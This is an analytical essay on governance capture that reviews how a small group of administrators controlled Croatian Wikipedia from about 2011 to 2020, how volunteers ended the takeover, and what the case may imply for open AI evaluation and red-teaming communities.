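# Governance capture in open communities: the Croatian Wikipedia takeover and what it implies for AI evaluation and red-team communities

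## Capture, self-governed communities and open AI evaluation

Governance capture happens when a minority gains control of how a community makes and enforces its rules and uses that control for its own ends. Scholars first described it in states. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) applied the idea to self-governed online communities, whose members write and enforce most of their own rules and choose their own officers. Their main case was Croatian Wikipedia, which a small group of administrators controlled from at least 2011 to 2020 and used to spread far-right bias and disinformation. Kharazian and her colleagues attributed the takeover to three conditions: the project was worth controlling, outsiders could not rise to positions of authority, and it ran on personal relationships instead of written rules.

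People who test AI models have meanwhile built open communities. Volunteers, academics, companies and government institutes share tests, vote on which model gives the better answer, check developers' safety claims and try to provoke models into misbehaving. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), engineers, regulators, journalists and people choosing a model to deploy act on the results. Nobody has documented a takeover like Croatian Wikipedia's in such a community, so any claim that one could happen rests on analogy.

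### Shaping the rules of the game

The idea of capture began with industries and their regulators. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. In 2000 Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann extended the idea to whole states. They focused on the countries of the former Soviet bloc, which were redistributing property and rewriting the "basic rules of the game" at the same time.

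*State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later statement to a South African commission of inquiry, uses the term state capture for cases where people or companies give officials illicit private benefits to get new laws and regulations written in their favour. In administrative corruption, by contrast, the payment buys a favourable application of a rule without changing the rule. A driver who pays a police officer to escape a traffic fine is engaging in administrative corruption, and so is a large firm that pays a politician for an exemption, however big the sum.

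In 1999, Hellman and Kaufmann's survey team questioned nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Where capture was widespread, the firms that practised it grew more than twice as fast as other firms, but business as a whole grew less than half as fast as in countries with little capture. These are correlations, but they fit the usual picture of capture, in which a few gain a lot and everyone else shares the losses.

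The original definition fits volunteer communities badly in one respect, because there is often nobody to pay. Wikipedia's administrators are unpaid, and the Croatian group held the offices itself. Research on states has also moved away from requiring payment. *State Capture* (2025), published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, centers its definition on control over public institutions for private advantage at the public's expense. This definition requires no bribe, and the captors can be inside or outside the state. Kharazian and colleagues also broaden the motive to include personal and ideological interests as well as financial ones.

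Looking for broken laws also doesn't help much. Hellman and Kaufmann point out that capture is often legal, since the people who control lawmaking also decide what the law forbids. Similarly, an administrator in a volunteer project may break no written rule because the project has none limiting administrators' powers.

Many problems in open projects don't change the rules or who makes them. Vandalism is the clearest example. In January 2009, someone edited the English Wikipedia pages of US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say falsely that both had died. Other editors could correct the pages under the existing rules.

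Gaming is subtler than capture. It means raising one's own score within the existing rules, or by evading them, without taking control of them. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model, customised to appeal to human voters, on Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they announced a change to their policies. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Meta got a flattering score, but Arena kept the power to change the rules and used it in response.

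Ordinary influence does aim to change the rules, but it does so openly and leaves the decision with whoever already held it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, invited public comment until 31 March 2026 on draft guidance for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted on the last day, presented findings from the researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents. The researchers said publicly that they wanted to affect the guidance. Anyone else could do the same, and NIST kept the final decision.

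Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or capture. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of 243 models on Arena, describes an undisclosed policy that let a few preferred developers test many variants in private and publish only the best one. Arena replied that it had had rules for pre-release testing since March 2024, and promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. A developer that exploits such a policy is gaming the leaderboard. Calling the episode capture would also require evidence that the preferred developers had gained control over the policy, but the audit attributes the policy to Arena.

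### How Wikipedia divides authority

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each a separate encyclopedia with its own community. They share a few fundamental principles, the Five Pillars, which include neutrality. Beyond that, according to Kharazian and colleagues, each community writes, interprets and enforces its own policies and picks its own leaders. The political economist Elinor Ostrom called such an arrangement "polycentric", meaning that it has many centres of decision, each with real authority.

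Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Administrators are volunteers with additional powers to block users, delete pages and "protect" a page so that only certain people can change it. They are not employees or agents of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site. Editors normally vote on candidates for administrator.

Bureaucrats, despite the name, are also volunteers. They have the technical power to add or remove administrators. On the English edition, a candidate for administrator with more than 75 per cent support usually passes, one with less than 65 per cent usually fails, and bureaucrats judge the cases in between. On a small edition, one or two active bureaucrats can decide who becomes an administrator.

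Checkusers can see technical data about accounts, including their internet addresses. This helps them work out whether several accounts belong to one person, who may be using the extra accounts, called sockpuppets, to fake support in an argument or election. A partisan checkuser can hide a rigged vote that a trustworthy one could expose. Some editions also elect an arbitration committee, a panel of editors who make binding rulings on disputes and misconduct.

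A Wikipedia edition can let anyone edit articles while a handful of friends decide who becomes an administrator. Bureaucratic openness refers to how easily ordinary contributors can rise to positions of authority. Croatian Wikipedia's weakness was its lack of bureaucratic openness, so the case is not a warning against letting anyone contribute.

Stewards and the Foundation both have authority over all the editions. Stewards are elected volunteers. The Foundation employs the staff and maintains the software, and its board of trustees makes the final decisions on strategy. In 2019 the board had ten seats: the volunteer communities filled five, the board itself filled four, and one was reserved for Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales (Sedrati, Stoyanova and colleagues, 2020, *Decentralization and Governance in IoT*). The central bodies have a great deal of formal power, but Foundation staff rarely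 intervene in how an edition governs itself, and Kharazian and colleagues call the central layer "incredibly thin" compared with that of a social media company.

Thin oversight leaves small editions vulnerable. Sedrati and colleagues observe that the first people to arrive in a given language can easily set their own rules and keep others out, and that outsiders may take a very long time to notice if nobody complains. They list this "mini-dictatorship" problem among the issues raised in a March 2018 interview with Katherine Maher, then the Foundation's executive director, when the Croatian group was still in power.

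### Who runs AI evaluation

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, including whether it behaves safely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people in the industry often say "evals" when they mean only benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Whoever controls a benchmark controls its questions, its answer key and how answers are scored to rank models.

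The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. With AI models, this often means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. Red-teamers can adapt their tests to what the model does, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every model. Authority over a red-teaming exercise therefore lies largely with whoever decides which failures count and who is told about them.

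Among the communities that do this work, shared repositories of tests look most like Wikipedia. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched Inspect Evals in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presents it as a remedy for duplicated work and missing peer review, since organisations had kept their own versions of the same benchmarks private. Anyone may submit a test, and maintainers, the people who decide what enters a shared software or benchmark project, accept or refuse it. By the launch, more than a dozen people had had contributions accepted. The founding organisations run the official version, but because the code is open, a dissatisfied group can make a fork, a copy that other people run independently.

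Leaderboards based on public votes involve many more people but give them less authority. On Arena, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks one. Arena counts only votes cast before the voter learns the models' names. AI developers supply the models. Visitors' votes determine the ranking, but visitors do not vote on how to compute it or which models to list. Arena's published rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, invites feedback and credits it with many past improvements, but the company makes the decisions. The company raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $1.7 billion, according to the reference article *Arena (AI platform)*.

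The members of a consortium are organisations, such as companies, universities or public bodies, that lend staff to a common project and publish under a common name. They usually make the decisions and jointly own the result, so a contributor who belongs to none of them has little standing. Governments form consortia too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which gives guidance on designing, running and debugging evaluations in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. Some projects combine organisations and individuals. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark, is credited to the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI, and a "Contributors Consortium" of the people who supplied material.

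Outside reviewers examine developers' claims about the safety of their own models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous assessment of this kind at the leading companies. The reviewers are specialists, so their "community" is more a profession than a crowd. They decide what to conclude, but the developer owns the model and most of the evidence, so it decides how much they see unless a law or contract entitles them to more.

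Red-team networks and competitions recruit more widely. A developer may keep a standing list of outside experts, or a sponsor may hold a contest that anyone can enter. Participants contribute attacks, but the organiser chooses the target, judges which attacks succeeded, and usually owns the findings and decides whether to publish them.

Few of these groups are self-governed as a Wikipedia edition is. Wikipedia editors can, at least in principle, elect their officers, but most AI evaluation projects have an owner who appoints them. A faction could still work its way up through the contributors and maintainers, as happened in Croatia. It could also bypass them and go directly to the owner or the funder, but the Croatian case provides no evidence about that route. Kharazian and colleagues based their explanation on 15 interviews, mostly with people from two Wikipedia editions, and they leave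 it to later research to determine whether the same dynamics appear elsewhere.

Groups that test AI may be especially vulnerable to capture now because their practices are still unsettled. In 2026, NIST described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Hellman and Kaufmann thought the post-Soviet states especially vulnerable because they were still writing their basic rules. States and leaderboards are very different, and unsettled rules may be all they have in common. But Croatian Wikipedia was also vulnerable, partly because its rules were unsettled and a few early arrivals could fill its offices.

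## How Croatian Wikipedia was taken over and recovered

Croatian Wikipedia opened in February 2003. A single Serbo-Croatian edition had existed since January 2002, and speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian could all read it with little trouble. Editions in all three national languages opened within about three months of each other, and the Serbo-Croatian edition continued alongside them. The new Croatian community was small, and the wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia had ended only four years before.

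### How the group took control

Kharazian and colleagues reconstructed the next few years from interviews, so the dates are approximate. The founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over, led by someone the researchers call Admin 1. A Croatian editor who had been on the project since 2005 remembered Admin 1 as someone who wanted to "rule Wikipedia". A founder of the Serbian edition said that Admin 1 cared more about keeping an inner group together than about making an encyclopedia.

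The same founder said that Admin 1 was for a period "practically the only active bureaucrat". One person therefore decided who could join the leadership, and the only way in was to be on good terms with its existing members. This is the recollection of someone from a neighbouring project, but every interviewee who knew both editions noticed the same difference in how they treated new officeholders.

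A second administrator, Admin 2, then built a personal following, which a steward who had worked on several misconduct cases described to the researchers as "a personality cult". Admin 2 later set up private channels off Wikipedia, mainly on Discord and Telegram. According to the steward, Admin 2 used these channels to install friendly administrators and two friendly checkusers, one of whom eventually fabricated account data to help defend against accusations. The group also used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections, and it had chosen the checkusers who could have exposed this.

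Decisions moved into the private chats too. A former Croatian editor described a few people who agreed on a position among themselves and then presented it to everyone else as more or less unanimous. Wikipedians call such a group a cabal, often as a joke. Private coordination can be legitimate, for example when editors collect evidence before bringing a misconduct case, but the steward objected to using it to make a project's key decisions. The steward thought cabals pose little risk to English Wikipedia, where older power structures are hard to subvert, but Croatian Wikipedia had not yet built such structures when its cabal formed.

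The administrators used blocks freely against people who criticised them. One blocked an editor for pointing out the project's far-right bias and cited a rule against hate speech. Another editor told the researchers that administrators watched the log of recent changes and repeatedly deleted material on LGBT subjects over points of language or style. In The Signpost (2019), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the Wikipedia editor GregorB described someone who filed a formal complaint against two administrators. One of the two deleted the complaint and blocked the complainant indefinitely.

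Many editors left, including some administrators who disagreed with the group. Some quit Wikipedia and others moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition. Each departure left one fewer person who might vote against the group or revert its edits, so its position became more secure without further effort.

A small group was enough to take over Croatian Wikipedia. In September 2013, according to the online newspaper The Daily Dot, the site had 466 editors who had been active in the previous 30 days, 27 of them administrators. In the first half of that year, only about 24 people were making more than 100 edits a month. A few dozen committed people therefore did much of the work, and a handful of allies among them could outlast or outvote the rest, even without sockpuppets.

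### What control did to the articles

Jasenovac was the third-largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. The Ustaša, a Croatian fascist movement, ran it while governing the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi puppet state, from 1941 to 1945. More than 83,000 people, mostly Serbs, Roma and Jews, died there, according to Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a "concentration and extermination camp". Kharazian and colleagues found that the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" in versions published between 2017 and 2020.

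The wording became more misleading during that period. The article had long used the term *sabirni logor*, literally "collection camp". Administrators defended the term by saying that it was a synonym for "concentration camp", which Milekić says is untrue, and that the Ustaša regime had used it. Until the late summer of 2018, the article also mentioned the terms "concentration camp" and "extermination camp", but "labour camp" then replaced them. The Croatian far right already used that euphemism, and a recent book by Igor Vukić had brought it into the mainstream. Vukić belonged to an association that claimed about 1,500 people had died at Jasenovac, mostly of illness. The Wikipedia article relied heavily on the book but cited press reviews of it instead of page numbers.

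The article also included a figure of 1,654 deaths from Roman Leljak, a self-described archive researcher. When an editor objected to it on an administrator's discussion page, the administrator blocked the editor for 30 days and called all other sources "fabrications and lies", according to GregorB's account in The Signpost.

The article gave historians' estimates and the deniers' much lower ones equal weight. This looks neutral, so a casual reader might not have noticed the distortion. But neutrality on Wikipedia depends on judging which sources are reliable, and on Croatian Wikipedia the group made that judgement and could block anyone who disputed it.

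An earlier case shows how administrators' technical powers helped keep disputed content in place. On 27 August 2013 an anonymous editor added a sentence to the article on anti-fascism, copied from a far-right website. It equated anti-fascism with, among other things, genocide and "genetic, spiritual, moral, and creative disorder". Another editor kept removing the sentence until an administrator protected the page with it still there. The same administrator continued to edit the protected article and even corrected a typo in the disputed sentence. The editor who had removed it received an indefinite block, and the blocking administrator listed the removal among the reasons.

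GregorB found administrators using the same tools on several other articles. One editor changed the description of Josip Broz Tito, Yugoslavia's communist leader, from "dictator" to "autocrat" and gave a source. An administrator accepted that Tito had been both but blocked the editor for 30 days for vandalism, so anyone reading only the block log would have seen an administrator dealing with a vandal. When someone added a sourced mention of wartime massacres to the article on the town of Glina, the same administrator removed it and protected the page, giving "frequent vandalism" as the reason. Attempts to call Ante Pavelić, the founder of the Ustaša, a fascist or a war criminal also failed, and an administrator reverted some of them.

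The distortions went well beyond Croatian history. For several months in 2018, the article on Gdańsk claimed that Poles had committed genocide against the German minority before Germany invaded Poland in 1939. The group also tried to insert right-wing political theories into hundreds of articles, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's later assessment, which The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reported in 2021.

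### Why correction took about a decade

The takeover was never secret. Editors began complaining around 2007, and news stories followed from 2010, according to Smallbones's June 2021 Signpost article, *Croatian Wikipedia*. In 2013 a group of exiled editors started a Facebook page to expose the worst articles, and in September the daily newspaper *Jutarnji list* covered the story. Within days Željko Jovanović, Croatia's education minister, warned pupils and students that much of the edition's content was falsified and told them to use Wikipedia in English or another major language instead.

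Publicity led to corrections in individual articles. The sentence about anti-fascism disappeared from Wikipedia shortly after *Jutarnji list* printed it, but the administrators who had protected it kept their positions, and the editor who had opposed it remained blocked. That September, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote that he was most interested in the allegations of extreme bias and of blocks for holding the wrong opinions. Six years later, GregorB judged that nothing of substance had changed.

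A second wave of coverage came in 2018. In March the regional news site Balkan Insight published Milekić's article "How Croatian Wikipedia Made a Concentration Camp Disappear", in which several Croatian historians said the edition was unreliable. The Foundation reportedly had no comment. By September the edition's article on Jasenovac had become worse, and Milekić expected the damage to continue because the Foundation had not reacted to warnings.

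Editors also tried Wikimedia's own procedure, the request for comment. This is an open discussion on Meta-Wiki, a site where volunteers from all the editions handle shared business. Participants try to agree on what to do about a problem someone has raised. Kharazian and colleagues list three such requests about Croatian Wikipedia. The titles are complaints about "hard line nationalism", administrator abuse, and site-wide abuse that violated the Five Pillars.

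A discussion of this kind can establish that something is wrong, but the Croatian editors would normally have had to act on it. The group had blocked or driven away many of the critics among them and was rigging the votes. Because the procedure relied on local editors, it worked worst for the communities that most needed outside help. Stewards and Foundation staff were outside the group's control, but the Foundation kept to its usual hands-off approach. Language was probably an obstacle as well, since most volunteers on Meta-Wiki could not have checked a dispute about Croatian history in Croatian sources.

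The breakthrough came in 2020, when editors opened a separate, narrower request for comment on whether to ban one administrator, username Kubura, from every Wikimedia project. According to Smallbones, Kubura led the group and had used sockpuppets and other abusive tactics. Blablubbs, a volunteer who joined the discussion partly because of the whitewashed history and the "draconian crackdowns on dissent", described an "army of socks". The discussion ended in November 2020 with a global ban on Kubura.

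Two differences probably helped this request succeed after the others had failed, though the reason is not certain. Volunteers can test an accusation of sockpuppetry against account data and editing patterns, without deciding who is right about Jasenovac. The request was also to expel one person, which the wider community already knew how to do. Nobody had an equivalent procedure for removing a whole project from its administrators' control.

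The group had kept control through a minister's public warning and years of bad press, but lost it within a few months once Kubura was gone. Kharazian and colleagues write that many of the administrators had lost their posts by 2020, and more lost their powers in March 2021. The local community elected replacements.

### The Foundation's assessment

The Wikimedia Foundation began planning a study of the affair in November 2020, while the discussion about Kubura was still going on. Its *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021) is dated 14 June 2021, is 61 pages long, and appeared in English, Croatian and both scripts of Serbian. The file page lists the Foundation's disinformation team as the author, but an outside expert carried out the study and remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. Jan Eissfeldt, then the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the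 expert was a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian with decades of experience analysing organised disinformation. The opinions were the expert's own and not necessarily the Foundation's.

The assessor concluded that the group had held de facto control from at least 2011 to 2020 and apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Its members had systematically written revisionist articles, often using questionable websites to present fringe views as fact. They had played down the convictions of Croatians by the UN war crimes tribunal and supported the wartime puppet state. Many of their articles matched the positions of a loose set of radical-right parties and populist movements. Sharing a party's views is weaker evidence of outside direction than taking its orders would be, and the assessor's description fits a circle of like-minded friends at least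 as well as an operation run from outside.

According to the assessor, when people raised concerns about bias or misconduct, the group's members made the facts seem relative, pointed to faults elsewhere, discredited the person complaining, or resorted to "outright bullying". These tactics and the blocks help explain why good evidence so often had no effect. The assessor called the takeover "project capture", by analogy with state capture, and warned that a project's community and content will decline when an organised, ideologically aligned group takes over its institutions.

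There were three recommendations:

1. The Croatian community should continue rebuilding a robust system of local governance and ask the rest of the Wikimedia movement for oversight and support where it needs them.
2. It should seek to choose administrators and other officers jointly with the other Serbo-Croatian communities.
3. These communities should explore merging back into the original Serbo-Croatian edition.

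The second and third follow from the assessor's view that splitting the language into national editions had deprived each one of editorial diversity. Kharazian and her colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. Joint selection would have made capture harder, because a faction would have had to win over a larger and more varied electorate. A merger would go further but would be much more contentious. One reader replied to Smallbones's article that Croatian and Serbian were not variants of a common language. The editions were still separate in April 2026.

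Requests for comment on Meta-Wiki had evidently failed to fix the Croatian project, and complainants had no adequate alternative. The assessor's sharpest criticism was that this showed a significant weakness in the global community and, by extension, in the Foundation's governance of its platform. Regulators were paying more attention to sites built on users' contributions, and a failure on this scale could undermine their confidence in self-governance. The assessor left the design of a better procedure to others because it was outside the study's scope.

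Eissfeldt conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks now identified in the report", particularly those of having separate editions for variants of one language. He said the Foundation aimed to evaluate projects openly with volunteers, but he did not promise a systematic programme. He also did not explain why the Foundation had not acted sooner on the complaints that editors, journalists and a government minister had been making since 2013, which it could have understood without knowing about those risks.

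### Who ended the takeover

A discussion among volunteers on Meta-Wiki led to the ban of Croatian Wikipedia's administrator, but press reports gave the Foundation much of the credit. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Foundation had banned the administrator after an investigation. This is unlikely, because the outside expert started work in February 2021, about three months after the ban.

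The same argument arose over an article in Wikipedia's own newspaper, which Smallbones had opened by suggesting that the assessment may have helped to resolve the case. A reader called Nosebagbear thought it premature to say so. Smallbones defended the cautious wording but agreed that the volunteers deserved all the credit, after ten years of trying "with little help from the WMF" (the Foundation). Smallbones had at first suspected the Foundation of trying to claim some of that credit but, on reflection, thought the assessment would be more useful the next time a project was captured, when it might shorten the process to three or four years.

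The evidence favours crediting the volunteers, and Kharazian and colleagues also attribute the removals largely to them. The Record dates the Foundation's involvement to 2020, after the sockpuppets were discovered, so staff may have helped behind the scenes before the assessment began. Even so, the Foundation joined an effort that volunteers had kept going for years. In March 2026, by contrast, it banned six Serbian Wikipedia editors on its own authority and gave no public explanation (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*).

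### The project since 2021

By June 2021, volunteers were rewriting the distorted articles, and some editors who had left were coming back. The assessor warned that the recovery was incomplete and that the banned administrators might try to regain control under new accounts.

Working conditions had improved by the time Kharazian and colleagues interviewed editors in 2022. "You can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia," one told them. The new administrators had welcomed this editor's article about minority languages in Croatia, which would have been "impossible" under the old ones. The written rules changed more slowly. In June 2021 the page on administrators still contained no procedure for removing one. By July 2022 it set out basic rules for their conduct, but at the end of October a policy on blocking was still a proposal. A newer administrator attributed part of the delay to the work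 of keeping vandalism off the site, which took up much of the time that could have gone into developing rules.

The number of regular editors rose and then fell. The Daily Dot counted roughly 150 in early 2013, when the group was firmly in control. Wikimedia's statistics show more than 200 people making at least five edits a month between 2020 and early 2022, but only about 135 in July 2024. The fall does not show that the reforms failed, since many things affect how many people edit, but it leaves few people to watch over the new officers. In 2026 Croatian Wikipedia had about 237,000 articles and 14 administrators, roughly half as many administrators as in 2013.

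## The three conditions and the evidence for them

The Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias ran on the same software, served people who could largely understand one another, and covered the same bitter history. All four showed some nationalist bias, but Kharazian and colleagues found that only the Croatian edition had lost control of its decision-making, dispute resolution and discipline. They set out to explain why, and in particular why Serbian Wikipedia, which opened on the same day in February 2003, had fared better.

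### Fifteen interviews

Kharazian interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Five worked across many editions, as stewards, Foundation staff or volunteers who patrol for vandalism. Five came from Croatian Wikipedia, four from Serbian Wikipedia and one from the English edition. Most interviews were by video, and the average length was a little over an hour. The researchers found their first interviewees through public lists of administrators, stewards and anti-vandalism volunteers, and through on-site discussions of how the projects were run. They then used those contacts to reach less visible people.

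The analysis used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from their material instead of starting with one and testing it. A team labelled the transcripts line by line and compared the labels at weekly meetings. Kharazian then grouped the most useful labels into themes and combined the themes into a model with three conditions. The interviews that suggested the explanation are therefore also the main evidence for it, and a real test would need new material.

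None of the three researchers speaks the local languages fluently. As a check, they ran governance discussions from the Croatian and Serbian editions through Google Translate and coded those too. The same themes came up, which is mildly reassuring, though the same team did all the coding.

Kharazian asked some interviewees directly which features made certain projects more vulnerable to abuse, so part of the explanation is their own theory of what went wrong. They gave this theory more than a year after the Croatian group had lost power, when everyone knew which project had failed and the Foundation had already published its account.

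### An audience worth capturing

The first condition is target value, meaning what a group would gain by controlling a community's output. According to Kharazian and colleagues, an encyclopedia was valuable to nationalists if it had many readers and if national stories resonated with its community. The researchers checked their interviewees' impressions of audience size against Wikimedia's statistics, including monthly averages for editors and devices since 2016.

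| Edition | Opened | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbo-Croatian | January 2002 | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | December 2002 | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Croatian | February 2003 | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbian | February 2003 | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |

The Serbo-Croatian edition had more than twice as many articles as the Croatian one, but far fewer people read it. A Croatian editor called it "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, because Google ranks the national editions first based on the searcher's location. Another editor said nobody would look for it, since nobody calls their language Serbo-Croatian. Its few contributors were often people who had tired of the national editions or been thrown out of them, and a Serbian editor described it as "a place for outcasts". They were a poor audience for nationalism, and interviewees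 who knew all four projects considered it by far the least contentious.

Bosnian Wikipedia is a less clear case. Bosnian has only about 2 million speakers, which limits the readership, but a Croatian editor said that nationalist agendas plagued the Bosnian edition too. In 2021 and 2022, anonymous tabloid sources accused several of its administrators of promoting a Croatian nationalist agenda. These accusations are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a small audience protects an edition from capture. Kharazian interviewed nobody who worked mainly on the Bosnian or Serbo-Croatian edition, so her evidence about both comes from editors of neighbouring editions and occasional contributors.

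Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia reached about the same number of devices, and national stories resonated on both. Target value can therefore explain why someone would want to control either project, but not why only one was captured. To explain that difference, the researchers examined how the two projects chose and restrained their officers.

### Who could become an administrator

A founder of Serbian Wikipedia told Kharazian that under its early policy, anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months became a bureaucrat, with the power to appoint others. Croatian Wikipedia had no comparable policy, and Admin 1 controlled appointments there.

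Although the Serbian policy let a hostile newcomer gain the power to block people after only a month, it also spread the power to make appointments among many people early on, so no single gatekeeper could fill the offices with friends. Kharazian and colleagues argue that it also helped by giving the project more defenders, with a wider range of views.

The number of editors matters because defending an encyclopedia takes more work than attacking it. Someone can insert a plausible falsehood in a minute, but refuting it may take an hour in a library, and most volunteers would rather write articles than patrol them. A volunteer who had led a campaign against climate-change denial across several editions said Wikipedia has good defences against disinformation, but "all of those mechanisms require editors, and a lot of them". Several interviewees described Croatian Wikipedia as "locked" to anyone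 outside the ruling group. People who might have defended it could not get the powers they needed, and many gave up.

One Serbian editor said the community had always been "a mixed bunch" in which no clan dominated, and another put the split between liberals and right-wingers at about half and half. Kharazian and colleagues cite research by Feng Shi and others, who found that politically divided teams wrote better Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science than like-minded teams did. The divided teams argued for longer, and the arguments seem to have improved the text.

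Division probably also protects a project from capture more directly. A Croatian editor said the administrators feared only another administrator challenging them over how they treated people. On Serbian Wikipedia, an administrator who abused the blocking tool had colleagues with political reasons to object.

It is less certain that the open policy produced this mixture. The policy made it easy for any newcomer to gain office, so if most newcomers to Serbian Wikipedia had shared the same politics, it would have promoted them just as quickly. The mixture may have depended as much on who was online in Serbia in the early 2000s as on how the project treated them.

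### Rules for the people in charge

The third condition is personalistic governance, or rule by trusted individuals with few written limits. Its opposite is formalisation, in which written rules and recognised organisations limit officers and let others hold them to account. One Serbian editor said Serbian Wikipedia had the "densest due process" of the group.

Its page on administrators links to a policy for electing them and for removing any who abuse their powers or lose the community's confidence. To vote, an editor needs an account that has been active for at least three months and has made a certain number of recent edits. This makes it harder to rig elections the way the Croatian group did, because someone with twenty sockpuppets must now edit from all twenty for months. A patient cheat can still manage it, and catching one depends on honest checkusers.

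Serbian Wikipedia also has a detailed blocking policy, which presents blocks as a way to prevent disruption, not as punishment. Croatian Wikipedia had no such policy. Its page on administrators described their role in general terms, listed everyone who had held the post, and quoted Jimmy Wales's advice against treating them as all-powerful. An editor given a 30-day block for disagreeing with an administrator could call it unfair, but could not point to a rule the administrator had broken.

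The Croatian group readily used rules, such as the ban on hate speech, against other people. One editor told Kharazian that the group "found these excuses to institutionalize their order". More rules of that kind would have given them more excuses. The project lacked rules that applied to the administrators, whom another editor compared to medieval lords ruling over serfs.

A steward explained why a project might never write such rules. On the steward's own medium-sized edition, any member who has lost confidence in an administrator can start a process that ends in a new election. Younger and smaller editions often have no similar process, because two or three people who know each other well don't see the need for one. If they later decide they need one, one of them may be able to block it.

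Kharazian and colleagues also count outside organisations as part of formalisation. In December 2005, Serbian editors founded what became Wikimedia Serbia, the fifth local Wikimedia chapter in the world. A chapter is a legally independent non-profit that supports Wikimedia's projects in one country. Chapters usually stay out of disputes over articles, but a registered organisation with public events and partners attracts attention, so people elsewhere in the Wikimedia movement are more likely to notice if the local encyclopedia starts to go wrong.

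The Serbian community also attracted people interested in teaching, photography and public outreach. A former Croatian editor with experience in community organising said that Croatian Wikipedia "never did projects" and never formed partnerships, so it attracted only people who wanted to edit pages. This editor thought outreach would have brought in people from civil society who knew how to run an organisation, along with more women and LGBT editors. This account is plausible, but it comes from one person, and it is unclear whether such recruits would have stayed once the blocks began.

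### The model

The researchers rated the risk of capture for each of the eight combinations of the three conditions. In the table, "closed" and "open" describe access to positions of authority, not to editing.

| Access to authority | How the project is run | Risk if target value is high | Risk if target value is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Personal relationships | Highest (Croatian Wikipedia) | Low |
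| Closed | Formal rules | Moderate | Low |
| Open | Personal relationships | Moderate | Low |
| Open | Formal rules | Low (Serbian Wikipedia) | Lowest |

The ratings rank the situations but don't give probabilities. Because a community is unlikely to want to reduce its own value, Kharazian and colleagues recommend the bottom row, where ordinary contributors can rise to positions of authority and rules constrain them once they do.

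Kharazian and colleagues became more cautious about how widely their model applies. In a two-page paper for a workshop in May 2023, they presented only the four combinations of access and rules, and suggested that their themes were probably important to nearly all young wikis and to self-governed online communities in general. In the full paper, they asked other researchers to test the idea in new settings, including with quantitative methods.

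### What a comparison of two editions can establish

Croatian Wikipedia had neither open access to authority nor formal limits on its officers, and Serbian Wikipedia had both. Comparing the two therefore can't establish whether openness provided all the protection, the rules did, or either would have been enough alone. The two "moderate" ratings are reasonable guesses about situations that the study did not observe.

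The details of the Croatian case offer some evidence that each condition did damage of its own, but they do not show how much. A lone bureaucrat's control over appointments was a failure of openness that no blocking policy would have fixed. Rigged elections were a failure of rules, and a minimum account age for voters would have made rigging harder. The installation of two friendly checkusers exploited both failures.

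Serbian Wikipedia may itself have been in one of the unobserved situations for a time. The founder who described the one-month policy called it "my initial approach", which sounds like one person's decision rather than a written rule. If the formal rules came later, the project was open but personalistic in its early years, and it survived. Kharazian and colleagues don't say when Serbian Wikipedia adopted its rules, so we don't know how long it ran that risk.

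It is harder to tell whether closed access and missing rules contributed to the takeover or resulted from it. A group that has captured a project will keep outsiders from office and will not want to write a procedure for its own removal, so both conditions are to be expected after a takeover, whatever the project looked like before. The version of the Croatian administrators' page that the researchers examined dates from 16 June 2021, months after the group lost power, so it is weak evidence of what the rules were while the group was gaining power.

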